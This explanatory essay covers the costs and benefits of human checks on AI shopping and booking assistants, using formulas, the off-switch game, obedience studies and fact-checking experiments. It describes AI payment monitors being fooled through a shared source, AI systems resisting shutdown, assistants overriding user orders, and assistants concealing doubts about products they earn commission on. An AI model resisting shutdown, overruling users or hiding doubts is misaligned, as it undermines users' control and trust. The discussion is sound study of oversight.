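Better displays can make checking cheaper. People found errors faster with the redesigned display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested, but they didn't judge answers much more accurately. In the formula, that lowers *r* and barely changes *d*. If a similar display cut the grocery check from 60 seconds to 40, the check would cost 17 cents and become worthwhile.

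A human check can be worth its cost even when errors are rare, if the worst mistake is very expensive. Suppose an assistant pays a $5,000 deposit on a holiday rental, and one such payment in a thousand goes to a fraudster who keeps it. If a two-minute check by the user would catch half of these frauds, it saves $2.50 on average. If those two minutes are worth 50 cents to the user, checking every time is worthwhile, even though nearly every check will find nothing.

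But the user needs outside information to catch half of the frauds, such as a phone number they already had for the owner. If the assistant copied the account number from a fake website, the approval screen will show that same number.

Automatic checks have the same weakness. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of AI monitors that approve payments. Every reliable way of fooling the monitors went through a source they shared. A rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments. The best rule that counted the monitors' votes was equally safe but blocked 7.4%. Counting sources therefore lowered *f* without using any of the user's time.

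### An assistant that can wait for an answer

An assistant could also work out for itself when to ask. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this choice, though its game was designed to study an AI system that could prevent people from switching it off. The system can act without asking, propose the action and wait, or do nothing. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or stops it. The system's only goal is to benefit the person, but it is uncertain how much the action would benefit them.

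Suppose an action is worth +10 to the user with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant acts, the user gets on average

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

A user who never makes mistakes would allow the good action and stop the bad one, so if the assistant asks, the user gets

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

If the user gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, the average becomes

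0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*

At an error rate of 40%, the expected payoff from asking falls to 2, and the user gains nothing from being asked. This result is a special case of the review condition, with *q* = 0.4, *L* and *F* both 10, *d* = 1 − *e* and *f* = *e*. The game leaves out the attention that answering takes. If answering lowers the user's payoff by 1, asking stops being worthwhile at an error rate of 30%.

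Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a user who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their model, the chance that the user allows an action worth *U* is

1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/*β*))

where a larger *β* means a more erratic user. With *β* = 10, the user decides wrongly 27% of the time when the action is worth plus or minus 10, and almost half of the time when it is worth plus or minus 1. At plus or minus 50, the error rate is below 1%. If real users were like this, their checks would be most reliable exactly where they matter most. But high stakes don't help a user who can't see that anything is wrong, as with the fraudster's account number.

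The value of asking the user depends on how unsure the assistant is. Suppose the assistant expects an action to be worth $10 to the user, and its uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $10. Asking a user who always answers correctly is then worth 83 cents on average. With a standard deviation of $5, asking is worth only 4 cents. If answering takes the user a minute, the assistant should ask in the first case and act in the second.

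An overconfident assistant will ask too rarely. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' off-switch game, an assistant that is certain what the user wants has no reason to wait for a person who might make a mistake. Sometimes it is right not to wait. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let its passenger switch it off. But an assistant could be just as certain that the user wants a flight with a 15-hour layover, and book it without asking.

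Making the assistant doubt everything doesn't solve this, because it then becomes bad at picking actions worth proposing. In simulations, the user did best when the assistant's uncertainty matched how much it didn't know. Exaggerating the uncertainty did more damage when the assistant had more options, which is a problem for an agent that picks among thousands of products.

These results assume specific forms for the assistant's uncertainty and the user's errors. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops both assumptions and proves that the assistant's best choice still depends on just five statistics. Another limitation is that the assistant in the game can learn what the user wants only by asking, while a shopping agent can also look at past orders.

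### Obeying an order or working out what the user meant

People make mistakes when they give orders as well as when they approve proposals. Someone who has bought twelve onions every month for two years might one day order twelve kilos, and an assistant that simply obeys will have them delivered.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compare an obedient assistant with one that infers the user's preferences from all the orders so far and does whatever best fits them. They prove that if the second assistant has an accurate model of the user, it does at least as well on average as the obedient one, and strictly better unless the user never makes mistakes. In their simulations, more erratic users eventually gained more from the second assistant, but the gain took longer because each order revealed less about what they wanted.

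An assistant that overrides apparent mistakes can leave the user worse off than one that follows orders if its model omits something the user cares about. Suppose an assistant compares flights only by price and duration. A traveller orders a $400 flight that lands at six in the evening to avoid a $350 flight of the same length that lands at three in the morning. Price and duration can't explain that choice, so the assistant treats it as a mistake and books the cheaper flight.

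In the simulations, assistants whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. When the models included irrelevant features instead, the assistants obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than one that always obeyed. A designer who isn't sure whether travellers care about arrival time should therefore include it in the model.

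Milli and colleagues also suggest a way for an assistant to detect that its model is missing a feature. The assistant obeys every order during a trial period. After each order, it infers the person's preferences from that order alone and checks whether someone with those preferences would have given it. With the inference method they recommend, orders should nearly always pass this check. If orders often fail, as with the flight that lands in the evening, the model probably lacks a feature and the assistant should go on obeying. With a trial of ten orders, this assistant did better than one without the check when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

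The simulated users all made random mistakes. Real people's mistakes are often systematic, as with the crisps in the earlier example, and an assistant would learn them as preferences. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people don't err at random, and conclude that for now assistants should lean towards obedience.

A grocery assistant can also ask the user a question instead of obeying or overruling the order. If it receives the order for twelve kilos of onions, it can ask whether the user meant twelve onions. The question takes a few seconds and comes only when an order looks odd, so it avoids most of the work of approving every order.

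### Letting the assistant handle the cases it is sure about

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested how to divide work between people and an AI system, using fact-checking as the task. People judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could look things up online and earned a bonus for each correct answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers adjusted its estimates so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated 70% likely to be true were true.

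In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and saw the AI's estimate every time. When the estimate was 50%, the AI could do no better than guess, but people were right 62% of the time. When the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than if they had followed it. The researchers used these results to design several ways of dividing the work and tested them on new participants.

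| Who decided | Correct answers | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | None |
| People without the AI's estimate | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People with the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

When people decided every case with the AI's help, they were less accurate than the AI alone, and only people working without the AI took longer. Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about and leaving the rest to people gave better results in less than half the time. Showing people the AI's estimates for those remaining cases made no measurable difference.

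Whether the human time was well spent depends on what a correct answer is worth. The last arrangement was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone, which is about one more correct answer for every 62 statements. At 20 seconds a statement, each extra correct answer took about 21 minutes of human time, or roughly $5.20 at $15 an hour. That is worth paying to avoid booking the wrong flight, but not to avoid buying the wrong brand of rice.

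People made poor use of the AI's estimates mainly because they trusted their own judgement too much. When they were certain a statement was false, it was true 29% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while having people give the AI's estimates their proper weight would have raised it by only 0.1 points. People also spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated as completely uncertain.

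*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that, in a separate set of experiments, dividing fact-checking cases between people and AI by confidence also beat either alone. People in those experiments relied too much on an assistant that showed its verdict and confidence, and did better with one that showed only search results and quotations from the evidence. For a shopper, the equivalent would be seeing the return policy itself instead of a note that the shop has a good one.

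### The shrinking share of cases that need a person

Agarwal and colleagues also estimated what would happen with a newer model, assuming people would respond to its estimates as they had to GPT-4o's.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| Accuracy if people decide every case with its help | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Accuracy with the best division of cases | 75.7% | 86.7% |
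| Share of cases that go to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With the newer model, people would still decide about one case in seven, but they would hardly improve the result. Requiring them to decide every case would lower accuracy by more than three percentage points. The researchers examined 20 of the newer model's apparent errors and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12, so the model is probably more accurate than the table indicates.

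How much review a system needs depends on more than its accuracy. Wang and colleagues cite an evaluation of two AI systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To make 76% of the results reliable, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, a difference of 96 reviews per thousand tasks. The second system was presumably better at indicating which of its answers were doubtful, which a buyer comparing accuracy scores wouldn't notice.

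In *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, Cho and Sun (2026) propose a way to decide which results can go out without review. In their case study, one AI component answered questions about financial reports and another scored the answers, sending weak ones back for revision. Experts judged a sample of the answers that had passed. The method used their judgements to set the minimum passing score and the maximum number of attempts, so that the error rate among unreviewed answers would very probably stay below 5%.

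As the experts judged more answers, the share of questions that the AI could safely handle alone rose from 2.5% to about 24%, and only about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. Simpler rules that relied on consistently high scores either broke the 5% limit or released at most 1.3% of the answers. The AI's own score was therefore a poor guide until experts had established how reliable it was.

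A household would struggle to collect this kind of evidence. Under the statistical test that Cho and Sun use, applied to a single rule at 95% confidence, a shopper would have to check 59 orders in a row without finding a mistake to establish that fewer than 5% are wrong. With weekly orders, that takes more than a year. One mistake raises the number to 93. The guarantee holds only while the system stays the same, so the shopper would have to start again after a model update. Providers and independent testers are much better placed to do this because they can check thousands of orders in a few days.

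### Approving less and keeping control

Most households make both small and large purchases, so they can choose which ones to check. In the following invented example, an assistant makes 95 small purchases and five large ones a year. Each small purchase has the same costs and error rate as the grocery order above, and each large one has those of the flight. In two of the rows, the assistant flags a fifth of the purchases as uncertain, and these contain 60% of the mistakes.

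| What the user approves | Cost of checking | Loss from remaining mistakes | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $113.00 | $113.00 |
| Every purchase | $30.35 | $56.50 | $86.85 |
| Purchases the assistant is unsure about | $6.01 | $79.10 | $85.11 |
| Large purchases | $6.60 | $75.50 | $82.10 |
| Large purchases, and small ones it is unsure about | $11.35 | $64.10 | $75.45 |

Checking every purchase prevents the most mistakes, but the last arrangement costs the user least overall. The gap would be wider if frequent requests made the user careless. If someone who checks all 100 purchases catches only a fifth of the mistakes, their total cost rises to about $121, more than if they had checked nothing.

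Having an assistant ask only when it is unsure works if it tends to be unsure where it is wrong. In the fact-checking experiment, GPT-4o's confidence estimates met this condition because the researchers had adjusted them using thousands of statements with known answers. A shopping agent that says it is "fairly confident" may not have been adjusted in a similar way. An assistant also can't be unsure about a birthday it has never heard of, and one that earns a commission on a product has little reason to express doubts about that product.

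A spending limit enforced by the payment system doesn't depend on the assistant's honesty or self-knowledge. It takes a minute to set and caps the damage from a duplicate order or a misplaced decimal point. It doesn't stop mistakes below the limit, and it will sometimes block a purchase the user wanted. The limit should rise as the assistant improves. For example, a one-minute check that catches half of the mistakes is worthwhile for possible losses above $10 when 5% of proposals are wrong, and above $50 when 1% are.

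Returns can replace approval when mistakes are obvious. Suppose the household notices 90% of wrong grocery items once they arrive, and getting a refund takes $4 worth of effort, while a mistake that isn't refunded loses $8. Mistakes then cost an average of 22 cents an order, compared with 40 cents without refunds. Approving each order without refunds costs 45 cents, including the time. With refunds, the user spends time only on orders that go wrong, and a mistake such as twelve kilos of onions is easier to notice on delivery than in a list.

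Some actions, such as sending a message or a bank transfer, can't be reversed. The web agent that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied asks for approval before taking such actions, which focuses the user's attention on them.

Even reversible actions can go wrong in ways that make them harder to undo. Wang and colleagues cite a test in which agents lost the confirmation of an action they had just taken. When the agents simply tried again, they duplicated the action in 53% of trials. In another test, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% when every request carried a unique code that let the receiving system recognise repeats. A shop that uses such codes can spare customers from having to return duplicate purchases.

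Undoing an action also doesn't correct the belief that led to it. Wang and colleagues had an AI model examine 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The model judged that returning the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, it traced the error to the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agents would have repeated it. Similarly, a household that returns the $9 coffee without telling the assistant why may get another bag next week.

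Periodic audits are useful for catching small, recurring losses that are hard to notice. If an assistant starts buying coffee that costs $2 a week more than an equally good one, the household may never notice, and loses $104 a year. Comparing a few prices every three months would reveal the problem after six or seven weeks on average, at a loss of about $13. If each comparison takes ten minutes and time is valued at $15 an hour, four comparisons cost $10 a year. They pay for themselves if such a problem is likely to arise more often than about once in nine years. The household should pick some of the items at random, because the assistant may be overspending most on purchases that look ordinary.
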